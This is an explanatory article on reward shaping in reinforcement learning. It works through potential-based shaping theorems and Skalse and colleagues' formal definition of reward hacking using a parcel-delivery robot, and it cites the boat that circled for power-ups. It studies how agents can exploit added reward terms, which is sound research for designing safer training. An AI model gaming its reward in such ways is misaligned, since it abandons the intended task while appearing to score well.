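# Reward shaping and reward hacking: when an added reward term changes which policy is optimal

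## What does it mean for an added reward to change the best policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards for what happens. A training algorithm gradually changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play strategy games, robots that handle objects and, in recent years, language models.

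The natural thing to reward is success at the task, but success can be so rare that the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot that registers success only after reaching, grasping and placing in sequence. So designers add small rewards for other things, such as getting closer or moving at all. Researchers call this reward shaping.

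The algorithm trains the agent on the sum of the original and added rewards, but the designer still judges the agent by the original reward. A behaviour can therefore earn the highest total reward and still be bad at the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) posed this as a mathematical question about which changes to the reward leave the best behaviour unchanged.

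### Policies and how a reward ranks them

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.) The model also has a probability for each starting state and a reward function, which assigns a number to every step.

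A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their sum, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor, gamma (γ), between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. The environment, the policy or both are usually partly random, so the return varies from run to run. We therefore compare policies by their expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. The expected return of a policy π is written J(π).

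The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return. Policies can tie, and all those with the highest expected return form the optimal set. For example, two routes tied for shortest to the same goal would both belong to it.

A simple example is a robot carrying a parcel in a world with one state and three actions. The robot can deliver the parcel, which earns 10 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). It can drop the parcel halfway, which earns 4 and also ends the episode. Or it can spin on the spot, which earns nothing and leaves it with the same three choices. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.9. The return is 10 for always delivering, 4 for always dropping the parcel, and 0 for always spinning. Always delivering is the only optimal policy.

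### Visit counts

A second way to compute an expected return makes the effect of an added reward much easier to see. We count how often a policy takes action a in state s, weighting an occurrence at step t by γᵗ instead of 1. The average of this count over all runs is the policy's discounted visit count, N(s, a). The robot that always delivers has a visit count of 1 for delivering and 0 for everything else. The robot that spins for ever has a visit count for spinning of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

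Each time the agent takes action a in state s at step t, its return grows by γᵗ times the reward R(s, a). (Where the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) stands for the average over next states.) Collecting the contributions that belong to the same state and action turns the expected return into a plain weighted sum, which is how Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it:

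J(π) = the sum, over all states and actions, of N(s, a) × R(s, a)

Expected return is linear in visit counts in the sense that the policy affects this formula only through those counts, and the reward affects it only through R.

The return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot spins with probability one half at every step and otherwise delivers. Its return is about 9.1, well above 5, the midpoint between always spinning (0) and always delivering (10), because it nearly always delivers within a few steps. Its discounted count of moments in the state is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. Half of that, 0.91, goes to delivering, which earns 10, so the return is 0.91 × 10, or 9.1.

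If F is a term added to the task reward R, the shaped reward is R + F. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy's expected return under the shaped reward is its expected return under R plus its expected return under F. If policy A leads policy B by 3 under R, B overtakes A under the shaped reward exactly when B's expected discounted return under F exceeds A's by more than 3. If F gives every policy the same extra return, their ranking stays the same. Whether F changes the ranking therefore depends on how the differences between policies' returns under F compare with the differences under R.

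### Shaping, hacking and the test

In the strict sense, reward shaping means keeping the task reward R and adding a term F to it. Training uses R + F, while evaluation uses only R. Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping from methods that replace the task reward, for instance with a reward model learned from human feedback.

Reward hacking is a broader notion. In ordinary use, it means that an agent gets a high score by doing something its designer did not want. In one much-cited case, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Skalse and colleagues describe the general pattern as an algorithm optimising a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, and performing poorly on the true one. They formally define a pair of reward functions as hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite ways.

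The idea of reward hacking applies to reward shaping when the task reward is treated as the true reward and the shaped reward as the proxy. This suggests testing any added term by whether it can reorder policies. If it cannot, any policy change that raises the shaped return also raises the task return. If it can, at least one policy change raises the shaped return but lowers the task return. A given algorithm may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they suggest that later work should weigh misordered policies by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them.

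Suppose the robot tends to freeze, and the designer adds a bonus b for every spin to get it moving. A robot that spins forever now earns 10b, since its visit count for spinning is 10. The other two plain policies never spin, so their returns don't change. The table shows the results for three sizes of bonus and includes a fourth policy that mixes spinning with delivery.

| Policy | No bonus | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 |
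|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always drop halfway | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always spin | 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Spin with probability 0.94, otherwise deliver | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 11.2 |

At b = 0.5, delivery is still the best policy, but spinning for ever now earns a higher shaped return than dropping the parcel halfway. At b = 1.2, spinning for ever is the best policy, so an algorithm that perfectly maximises the shaped return will produce a robot that never delivers anything.

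The mixed policy's visit counts are a weighted average of those for delivering and endless spinning (about 39% delivery and 61% endless spinning). Its return is therefore the same weighted average of their returns, whatever the rewards are, so it always falls between the two. No mixture in this example can beat the best of the three plain policies, so comparing those three is enough to find the best policy.

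### Three strengths of safety

"The bonus is safe" could mean several things, and the robot with b = 0.5 shows why it is worth being precise.

The strictest guarantee is that the added reward preserves the whole ordering of policies. For any two policies, the one that is better under the task reward must also be better under the shaped reward, and ties must remain ties. A bonus of 0.5 breaks this guarantee. A bonus of 0.2 also breaks it, even though the plain policies stay in order at 10, 4 and 2. The mixed policy delays delivery for so long that it earns only 3.9 under the task reward, slightly less than dropping the parcel halfway, but with the bonus it earns 5.1, which is more. A smaller bonus would require a more carefully chosen mixture, but some mixture always changes the ordering, so no spin bonus above zero preserves it.

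Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some policies either order the policies identically or form a hackable pair. Under these conditions, an added term that changes the ordering at all must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies.

The ranking of policies below the best one matters because training often ends at one of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the algorithms people use in practice can miss the best policy, which is a reason to keep the whole ordering intact. Suppose the parcel robot has not yet discovered delivery and knows only how to drop the parcel and how to spin. At b = 0.5 the best policy is unchanged, but switching from dropping to spinning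 raises the robot's shaped return from 4 to 5 and lowers its task return from 4 to 0.

A weaker guarantee is that the set of optimal policies stays the same, even if the ranking of the other policies changes. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats preserving only the optimal policy as the least restrictive form of preserving the ordering. The parcel robot has this guarantee at b = 0.2 and b = 0.5, but not at b = 1.2. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) splits the requirement into two conditions, that every optimal action stays optimal and that every suboptimal action stays suboptimal. A bonus that gave endless spinning exactly the same return as delivery would meet the first condition but violate the second. Both behaviors would then be optimal, so the reward would not favor delivery over never delivering.

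The weakest useful guarantee is that every policy that is optimal under the shaped reward was already optimal under the task reward. This is weaker than preserving the whole optimal set, because the added reward may break ties between optimal policies, though it may not make a suboptimal policy optimal. Suppose the customer's house has two doors, delivery at either one earns 10, and the designer adds 0.1 for using the left door. Using the right door is no longer optimal, but nothing is lost under the task reward, because using the left door was already optimal. When the task has only one optimal policy, as with the single-door robot, the guarantee is equivalent to preserving the optimal set, because a finite problem of this kind always has an optimal policy under the shaped reward, and the guarantee allows only the original one.

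These guarantees differ for a particular task reward. They stop differing if the designer wants an added term that is safe whatever the task reward happens to be. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that, under this demand, keeping the optimal set is equivalent to keeping the whole ordering, and that both hold exactly when all policies tie under F alone. Their argument starts from a task reward of zero. Every policy is optimal under it, so if F preserves the optimal set, every policy must be optimal under F as well, which means that F gives them all the same expected return. A term like that adds a constant to everybody's score and cannot reorder anything. (Potential-based terms, built from differences in a number attached to each state, are the standard example.)

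Testing the weakest guarantee requires a different task reward, because no policy can become newly optimal when every policy is already optimal. Let R be −F/2. The shaped reward is then F/2, so the policies that collect the most F are the best under the shaped reward and the worst under R. Unless all policies tie under F, there is therefore some task reward for which adding F makes the worst policies optimal. This means that even the weakest guarantee holds for every task reward only if F meets the strictest condition. If the task reward is known, F can meet a looser condition, and a spin bonus of 0.5 is acceptable provided that training reaches the optimum.

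We use the task reward as the standard here, assuming that it expresses what the designer wants. For the parcel robot, this means assuming that a parcel left halfway is worth four tenths of a delivered one. If a parcel abandoned on the pavement is worth nothing to the customer, the reward of 4 is a mistake in the task reward, and comparing how policies rank with and without a bonus will not reveal it. We will have to question this assumption later, but we keep it for now because we need a fixed standard to judge whether a change in the best policy is for the worse.

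## Which added terms leave every policy in its place?

An added term is safe for every task reward only if all policies collect the same expected return from it. That sounds hard to arrange, since different policies visit different states and stay in them for different lengths of time. Ng and colleagues found a simple way to do it. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. The numbers can be anything, but they are usually a guess at how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added term is

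F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent loses the potential of the state it leaves and gains the potential of the state it enters multiplied by the discount factor.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Their argument also shows that the term preserves the ordering of all policies, because from any given state s it lowers every policy's expected return by exactly Φ(s). They also proved a converse, covered in the next section, that any other kind of term can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

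We can check this on the parcel robot, with gamma still at 0.9. Let the potential be 5 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 once the episode is over. Delivering and dropping the parcel both take the potential from 5 to 0, so each adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. A spin leaves the potential at 5 and adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The robot that spins forever has a visit count of 10 for spinning, so its added reward also totals 10 × (−0.5) = −5.

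| Policy | Task return | Return from F | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Always drop halfway | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Always spin | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Spin with probability 0.94, otherwise deliver | 3.9 | −5 | −1.1 |

The last row is the policy that a spin bonus of only 0.2 had lifted above dropping the parcel. Here it stays just below.

### Adding up the term along a run

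Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the first three steps contribute:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first part of each line cancels the second part of the next. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and takes the first part with it, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. If the episode ends, the first part is zero provided that the end state has a potential of zero. Either way the run's return changes by −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so no policy can get more out of F than another. (If there are several possible starting states, every policy loses the same weighted average of their potentials. For a language model the starting state is the prompt, so the loss would depend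 on the prompt alone.)

The cancellation happens on every run, however likely that run is, so the designer doesn't need to know the environment's transition probabilities. The ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential is a poor estimate of how close each state is to the goal, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this.

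The gamma in F matters, though. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, specify that it must equal the learning algorithm's discount factor. Suppose the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The robot now loses nothing by spinning, and the three plain policies earn 5, −1 and 0, so spinning for ever beats dropping the parcel. With a potential of 12 instead of 5, they earn −2, −8 and 0, and spinning for ever is optimal. Leaving out gamma has the same effect as rewarding the robot with a tenth of the potential for every spin. These are the spin bonuses of 0.5 and 1.2 from the previous section, with a constant subtracted from every policy's return.

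### The same result from the Bellman equation

The second proof looks at one decision at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For the parcel robot, Q* is 10 for delivering, 4 for dropping and 9 for spinning, because a robot that spins once can still deliver one step later. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action after it:

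Q*(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here "max" means the largest value over all actions a′ available in s′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average over s′ of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The middle of the bracket is F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

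Q̂(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. When gamma is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values under the shaped reward. Every action in a state loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. The robot's values go from 10, 4 and 9 to 5, −1 and 4.

The same argument applies to a policy that isn't optimal if we replace the maximum with an average over the actions the policy takes. The policy's value from state s then falls by Φ(s). As Ng and colleagues noted, this means that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. A policy that fell 0.3 short of the best return still falls 0.3 short. However, a policy's percentage of the best return can change. If a policy earns 9 when the best earns 10, it reaches 90% of the best return, but a potential of 5 at the start reduces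 those returns to 4 and 5, so the policy reaches only 80%.

### What the term is for

Although every policy loses the same amount, the added term is useful because it changes when the rewards arrive. Suppose the robot's starting potential is 10, the best return it can get from there. Delivering now gives an immediate reward of 0, dropping gives −6 and spinning gives −1, so a robot that considered only the next reward would correctly choose to deliver.

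In general, if the potential of every state equals the optimal return from that state, the optimal return under the shaped reward is zero everywhere, and learning becomes easy. Finding those potentials means solving the original problem, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a grid with a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of squares left to travel, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves.

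Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms the term has the same effect as using the potentials as initial estimates of Q. Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential made shaping measurably more effective, although in the idealised theory it should make no difference. The theorem establishes which policies are best under the shaped reward, but not how quickly an algorithm will find them.

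### Going round in circles

With a plain bonus for progress, an agent can gain by going back and collecting the bonus again. A potential-based term removes this incentive by adding a penalty for going back. Suppose one room has potential 0, the next has potential 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking into the second room earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Walking out again gives a reward of −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing.

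A loop can earn shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but the agent would have earned just as much from F by doing something else. Suppose the robot's starting potential is −5 instead of 5. Each spin now earns 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, the same as the spin bonus, and a robot that spins for ever collects a discounted total of 5. The robots that deliver or drop the parcel also collect 5, all at once, when they leave the starting state. The returns for delivering, dropping and spinning are therefore 15, 9 and 5, which keeps the original ranking. With the plain bonus they were 10, 4 and 5, because only the spinning robot received it.

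### How the episode ends

When an episode stops after n steps, the telescoping sum leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ). So far we have removed this term by setting the end state's potential to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that omitting this condition can change the best policy, because the agent's actions help determine where the episode stops.

Suppose the designer bases the potential on how far the parcel has travelled. He sets it to 0 on delivery, but it stays at 8 when the robot drops the parcel halfway. Dropping the parcel then earns 4 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 6.2, while delivering it still earns 5, so the best policy is to drop it. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent should prefer the first, but with shaping it prefers the second for any gamma above 10/99,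 or about 0.1.

The problem arises because the episode ends. If the simulation kept running after the drop, the robot would stay in a state with potential 8 forever, and F would be 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8 on every step. Discounted back to the start, these penalties would total 7.2 and exactly cancel the 7.2 that the robot gained by arriving. Training software normally ends the episode on arrival, so the robot keeps the gain. Setting the potential of every end state to zero removes that gain.

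Grześ had earlier suggested a different repair, setting F itself to zero on the last step. He shows in the 2017 paper that this doesn't work, because the states just before the end can have the same differences in potential.

Time limits cause the same problem less obviously. If the software cuts every episode off after ten steps, whatever state the agent is in at that moment is an end state. Suppose the robot's starting potential is 20, delivering the parcel earns −10, and dropping it earns −16. A robot that spins until the cut-off ends in a state with potential 20, so it earns about −13, which is more than the robot that drops the parcel. The remedy is to count the potential as zero where a run stops, while letting the same state keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

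With discounting, giving every ending the same potential can still change how policies rank, because γⁿ depends on how long the episode lasted. With a potential of −8 at every ending and 5 at the start, delivering earns −2.2, dropping earns −8.2 and spinning for ever earns −5. The robot gains by delaying the end, so spinning now ranks above dropping.

### When there is no discounting

If γ is 1, F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and adding a constant to every potential leaves F unchanged. Giving all end states the same potential therefore works as well as giving them a potential of zero, as Grześ also found. Without discounting, however, γⁿ no longer shrinks, so in a run that never ends, the current state's potential never drops out of the total shaping reward.

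Ng and colleagues therefore added two assumptions for this case. There must be a final state that the agent can't leave and that yields no further reward, and every policy must reach it with probability 1 from any starting state. The parcel robot violates the second assumption because it can spin forever. With gamma at 1 and a starting potential of 5, delivering earns 5, dropping earns −1 and spinning earns 0, so spinning now ranks above dropping, although it was the worst of the three under the task reward alone.

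Suppose each spin has a one in a hundred chance of draining the battery and ending the episode. The episode then ends eventually under every policy, so the spinning robot loses its 5 like the others, and the returns go back to 5, −1 and −5.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by estimating it from the agent's own experience. Some researchers had argued that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, provided that the term takes the form

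F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. What the agent receives on entering a state must match what it gives up on leaving, even if the designer has revised the potential in between. The sum then telescopes as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀). To demonstrate the point, they trained agents with random potentials that never stabilised.

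The time indices in F are easy to get wrong. Suppose the potential of the robot's starting state is 20 at first and falls to 5 after one step. A robot that delivers immediately earns 10 − 20 = −10. One that spins once and then delivers should earn 9 − 20 = −11, since its discounted task reward is 9. With the correct indices, the spin adds 0.9 × 5 − 20 = −15.5 and the delivery adds 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5, for a total of −11. But a programmer might well compute both terms of F from the potential in force when the robot acts. The spin then adds 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, the total is 2.5, and the robot does better by waiting for the potential to fall than by delivering immediately.

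Many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that keeping the old potential for the state the agent left while recomputing the potential for the state it entered breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both from the current potential gives an ordinary fixed term, but the shaped reward then changes whenever the potential is revised. He also notes that if the potential depends on the learner's internal quantities, such as its value estimates, the theorem's guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those quantities and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

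Letting the potential depend on the action is even riskier. The added rewards then sum to minus the potential of the first action, which the agent chooses. If delivering has a potential of 8 and the other actions have 0, delivering earns 2 after shaping and dropping earns 4. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes that a learner has to remove such potentials from its final Q-values to be sure of the right policy. It also describes a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues for converting any added reward into a potential over states, actions and times. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion could change the optimal policy.

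### Other changes that keep the ordering

Once the task reward and the environment are known, other changes besides potential-based terms are also harmless. For a fixed environment and discount factor, Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when we can turn one into the other by adding a potential-based term, multiplying by a positive number, and redistributing reward over next states without changing its average.

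Multiplying the reward by 2 doubles every return, so the robot's returns of 10, 4 and 0 become 20, 8 and 0. This is the same as adding a term F equal to R. F keeps the policies in the same order only because it was chosen to match this particular R. Adding the same F to a different task reward could easily change their order.

The list omits a constant added on every step because, when episodes never end, it is a special case of a potential-based term. A constant c then adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the return of every policy, and a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state produces the same term. When episodes do end, the potential would have to be zero at the end, which a plain constant doesn't account for. The agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends, so if the constant is positive, it collects more by staying longer. A constant of 1.2 per step brings the parcel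 robot's returns to 11.2 for delivering, 5.2 for dropping and 12 for spinning forever.

A penalty on every step has the opposite effect and can favor policies that end the episode sooner. Suppose delivery takes three steps while dropping still takes one. Delivering is then worth 8.1 and dropping 4. With a penalty of 2.5 per step, delivering is worth about 1.3 and dropping 1.5, so dropping becomes the better choice. If every episode has the same fixed length, the constant doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy receives it the same number of times.

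Redistribution applies when the reward depends on where the agent ends up as well as on what it does. Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, define it as any change that leaves the average reward for each state and action the same. Suppose customers accept half of the robot's parcels and neighbours accept the other half, and the task reward is 10 in both cases. The designer adds 10 when a customer accepts the parcel and subtracts 10 when a neighbour does. The reward for a delivery is now either 20 or 0, but the average is still 10, so no policy's expected return has changed.

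This depends on the customers being at home half the time. If the designer trained the robot in a simulation and only one customer in ten is at home on the real street, delivering gives an average reward of 2, and the robot would get more by dropping the parcel, which gives 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a redistribution that was harmless in the first environment can set the average reward in the second to any value, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two.

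## Why can every other kind of term reorder policies somewhere?

Ng and colleagues proved the converse. If a designer picks the added term first, an opponent who has seen it can always choose transition probabilities and a task reward that make a wrong policy optimal, unless the term is potential-based.

The theorem shows only that the term does harm in at least one combination of environment and task, not that it does harm in most environments. A designer who knows the environment and the task may be able to use such a term safely.

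We have already shown that if two policies collect different amounts from F, adding F is harmful for some task reward. To finish the proof, we need to find an environment in which two policies collect different amounts.

### A detour worth 3

Suppose the agent starts in state 1. It can end the episode at once or move to state 2, where every action ends the episode. The added term is 3 for the step from state 1 to state 2 and 0 for every other step. The task reward is 1.5 for ending the episode from state 1 and 0 for every other step.

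| Route | Task reward | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the end | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Through state 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Under the task reward, the direct route earns 1.5 and the other route earns 0. Once the designer adds the term, the other route earns 3 while the direct route still earns 1.5, so the optimal route changes. The same change happens for any task reward between 0 and 3 for the direct route. If the direct route earned 10, it would remain optimal.

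The same comparison works for other terms. Going through state 2 earns F(1, 2) on the first step and F(2, end) on the second, while the direct route earns F(1, end). With discounting, the detour's advantage is

Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, end) − F(1, end)

The opponent gives a task reward of |Δ|/2 to the direct route if Δ is positive, or to the detour if Δ is negative. That route is better under the task reward alone, but the other route has the higher total reward once the term is added.

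Now try a potential-based term, with a potential of zero at the end. The detour earns

γΦ(2) − Φ(1) + γ(0 − Φ(2)) = −Φ(1)

and the direct route earns 0 − Φ(1), which is the same. Δ is therefore zero whatever the potentials are, and the opponent has nothing to work with. The designer can even keep the reward of 3 for entering state 2. With gamma at 0.9, a potential of 0 in state 1 and 3.33 in state 2 gives the agent 3 on the way in and −3.33 on the way out. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as −3 and cancels the gain.

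### Why no other term escapes

This would prove little if some other kind of term also had a Δ of zero for every pair of states. No such term exists. Suppose Δ is zero for every pair s and s′. Rearranging the formula gives

F(s, s′) = F(s, end) − γF(s′, end)

Let Φ(s) be −F(s, end). The right-hand side becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so F is potential-based. Any term that is not potential-based must therefore have a nonzero Δ for at least one pair of states, and the opponent can build the two routes from that pair.

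The two states can be the same. A spin leaves the parcel robot where it was, so a spin bonus of b has F(s, s) = b and F(s, end) = 0, which gives Δ = b. The opponent can let the robot choose between ending the episode and spinning for ever, which increases the advantage from b to 10b. With a bonus of 0.2, delivery was still clearly the best policy when it was worth 10. But if a delivery is worth only 1 and a dropped parcel 0.4, spinning for ever earns 2 and is the best policy.

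A term can also depend on the action. If it gives different amounts for two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state, the opponent can reorder policies just by offering the agent a choice between those actions.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends both halves of the theorem to games with several players. The result concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Adding a potential-based term to each player's reward preserves the equilibria of every such game. For terms of any other kind, there may be a game in which an equilibrium under the shaped rewards is not one under the original rewards.

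### When the designer knows part of the environment

So far, the opponent has been free to connect any state to any other. Designers usually know that some transitions are impossible. In a grid world with unknown walls, for example, the agent can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Ruling out such jumps might make room for other safe terms.

Jenner and colleagues showed that even when a designer can rule out some transitions, potential-based terms are often still the only ones guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. They assume a discount factor below 1 and treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves. The designer's knowledge can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow for every transition that the designer cannot rule out, labeled with the action that might cause it. The result holds if, whenever arrows lead from one state to two different states, one action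 might lead to the first and a different action to the second. In that case, only potential-based terms preserve the optimal policies in every environment consistent with the graph, whatever the task reward.

The condition matters. Suppose every episode starts with a coin toss, and the agent has only one available action until the coin lands. The designer adds a reward of 5 for heads and nothing elsewhere. This term isn't potential-based, but no policy can influence the toss, so the term adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, however biased the coin is.

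Jenner and colleagues also describe a way of checking a term piece by piece, by comparing the discounted totals of F along two two-step routes with the same start and finish. A potential-based term always gives equal totals. (The example with states 1 and 2 fits this pattern if the agent that ends directly then waits one step in the end state.) If any two steps out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later, equal totals on every such pair of routes also guarantee that the term is potential-based.

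### When the environment and the task are fixed

If the designer knows both the environment and the task reward, many more terms keep the best policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the set of optimal policies in a given environment. The optimal value of each state under the new reward, Ψ(s), can be any number. An action's value is its average new reward plus the discounted average of Ψ over the states it leads to. This value must equal Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s, and be less than Ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action.

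If the parcel robot gets a bonus of 0.3 for each spin and Ψ is 10 while it holds the parcel, spinning once is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3. Delivering is worth 10 and dropping is worth 4. Delivering is still the best action, but the bonus cuts its lead over a single spin from 1 to 0.7. A potential-based term would not change that lead, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

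Preserving the whole ordering is much harder. By Skalse and Abate's result, the spin bonus would have to be some mix of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states, and it is not. Redistribution changes nothing here, because each of the robot's actions has only one outcome. Scaling by c and adding a shaping term with potential φ in the starting state turns the rewards of 10 and 4 into 10c − φ and 4c − φ. The bonus leaves both rewards unchanged, so c must be 1 and φ must be 0. But those values also leave the reward for spinning at 0, while the bonus raises it to 0.3.

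So a bonus of 0.3 must change the ordering somewhere. The three plain policies keep their order, with shaped returns of 10 for delivering, 4 for dropping and 3 for spinning, so the change must involve policies that act at random.

### Rewards that never disagree

Whether two rewards form a hackable pair depends on the environment and on the set of policies under comparison. In symbols, Skalse and colleagues require the set to contain two policies π and π′ such that

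J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Both inequalities are strict, so there is no conflict if one reward separates two policies and the other ties them. It makes no difference which reward is the proxy, because swapping the two policies gives the same condition with the rewards exchanged.

A pair of rewards is unhackable if both order all policies identically, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable. A proxy that tied some policies the true reward ranks differently, but never reversed the true ranking, would be very useful. But no other unhackable pair exists over the set of all policies, including random ones.

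The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of the episode and follow one of two policies until the end. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. If the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, its expected return under either reward rises linearly with λ.

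For any other policy π, the mixture therefore ties with π at one value of λ under the first reward and at one value under the second. If these values differed, any λ strictly between them would give a mixture that beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other. That would be a disagreement, so the values must be equal. Every policy is then the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the orderings are identical.

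With the spin bonus of 0.3, delivering the parcel still earns 10 and dropping it still earns 4, but spinning forever earns 3 instead of 0. The ranking of these three policies is unchanged. A mixture that delivers with probability λ and otherwise spins forever earns 10λ under the task reward and 3 + 7λ under the shaped reward. It ties with dropping at λ = 0.4 under the task reward and at λ = 1/7, or about 0.14, under the shaped reward. For any λ between these two values, the mixture is worse than dropping under the task reward but better under the shaped reward.

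The robot can behave like this without an opening coin toss. Suppose that at each step it delivers with probability 0.05 and otherwise spins. Its discounted count of steps in the starting state is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.90. Delivering accounts for 0.345 of that and spinning for 6.55. A mixture with λ = 0.345, which is inside the range, has the same visit counts. The spins add 6.55 × 0.3, or about 1.97, to a task return of 3.45.

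| Policy | Task return | Shaped return, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 10 | 10 |
| Always drop halfway | 4 | 4 |
| Always spin | 0 | 3 |
| Deliver with probability 0.05, otherwise spin | 3.45 | 5.41 |

The last two columns rank the second and fourth rows in opposite orders. A robot that switches from dropping the parcel to the mixed policy gains 1.41 in shaped return and loses 0.55 in task return. The loss in task return is temporary if training goes on raising the probability of delivery, because both returns then climb to 10, but if training stops early, the robot is left with the worse policy.

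### Policies close to the best

In larger environments, tossing a coin once differs from randomising at every step. In a hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent that picks left or right at the start and sticks to its choice will reach one of the ends, while an agent that picks again at every step wanders about. Skalse and colleagues therefore needed a different proof for policies that look only at the current state, and it relies on expected return being linear in visit counts.

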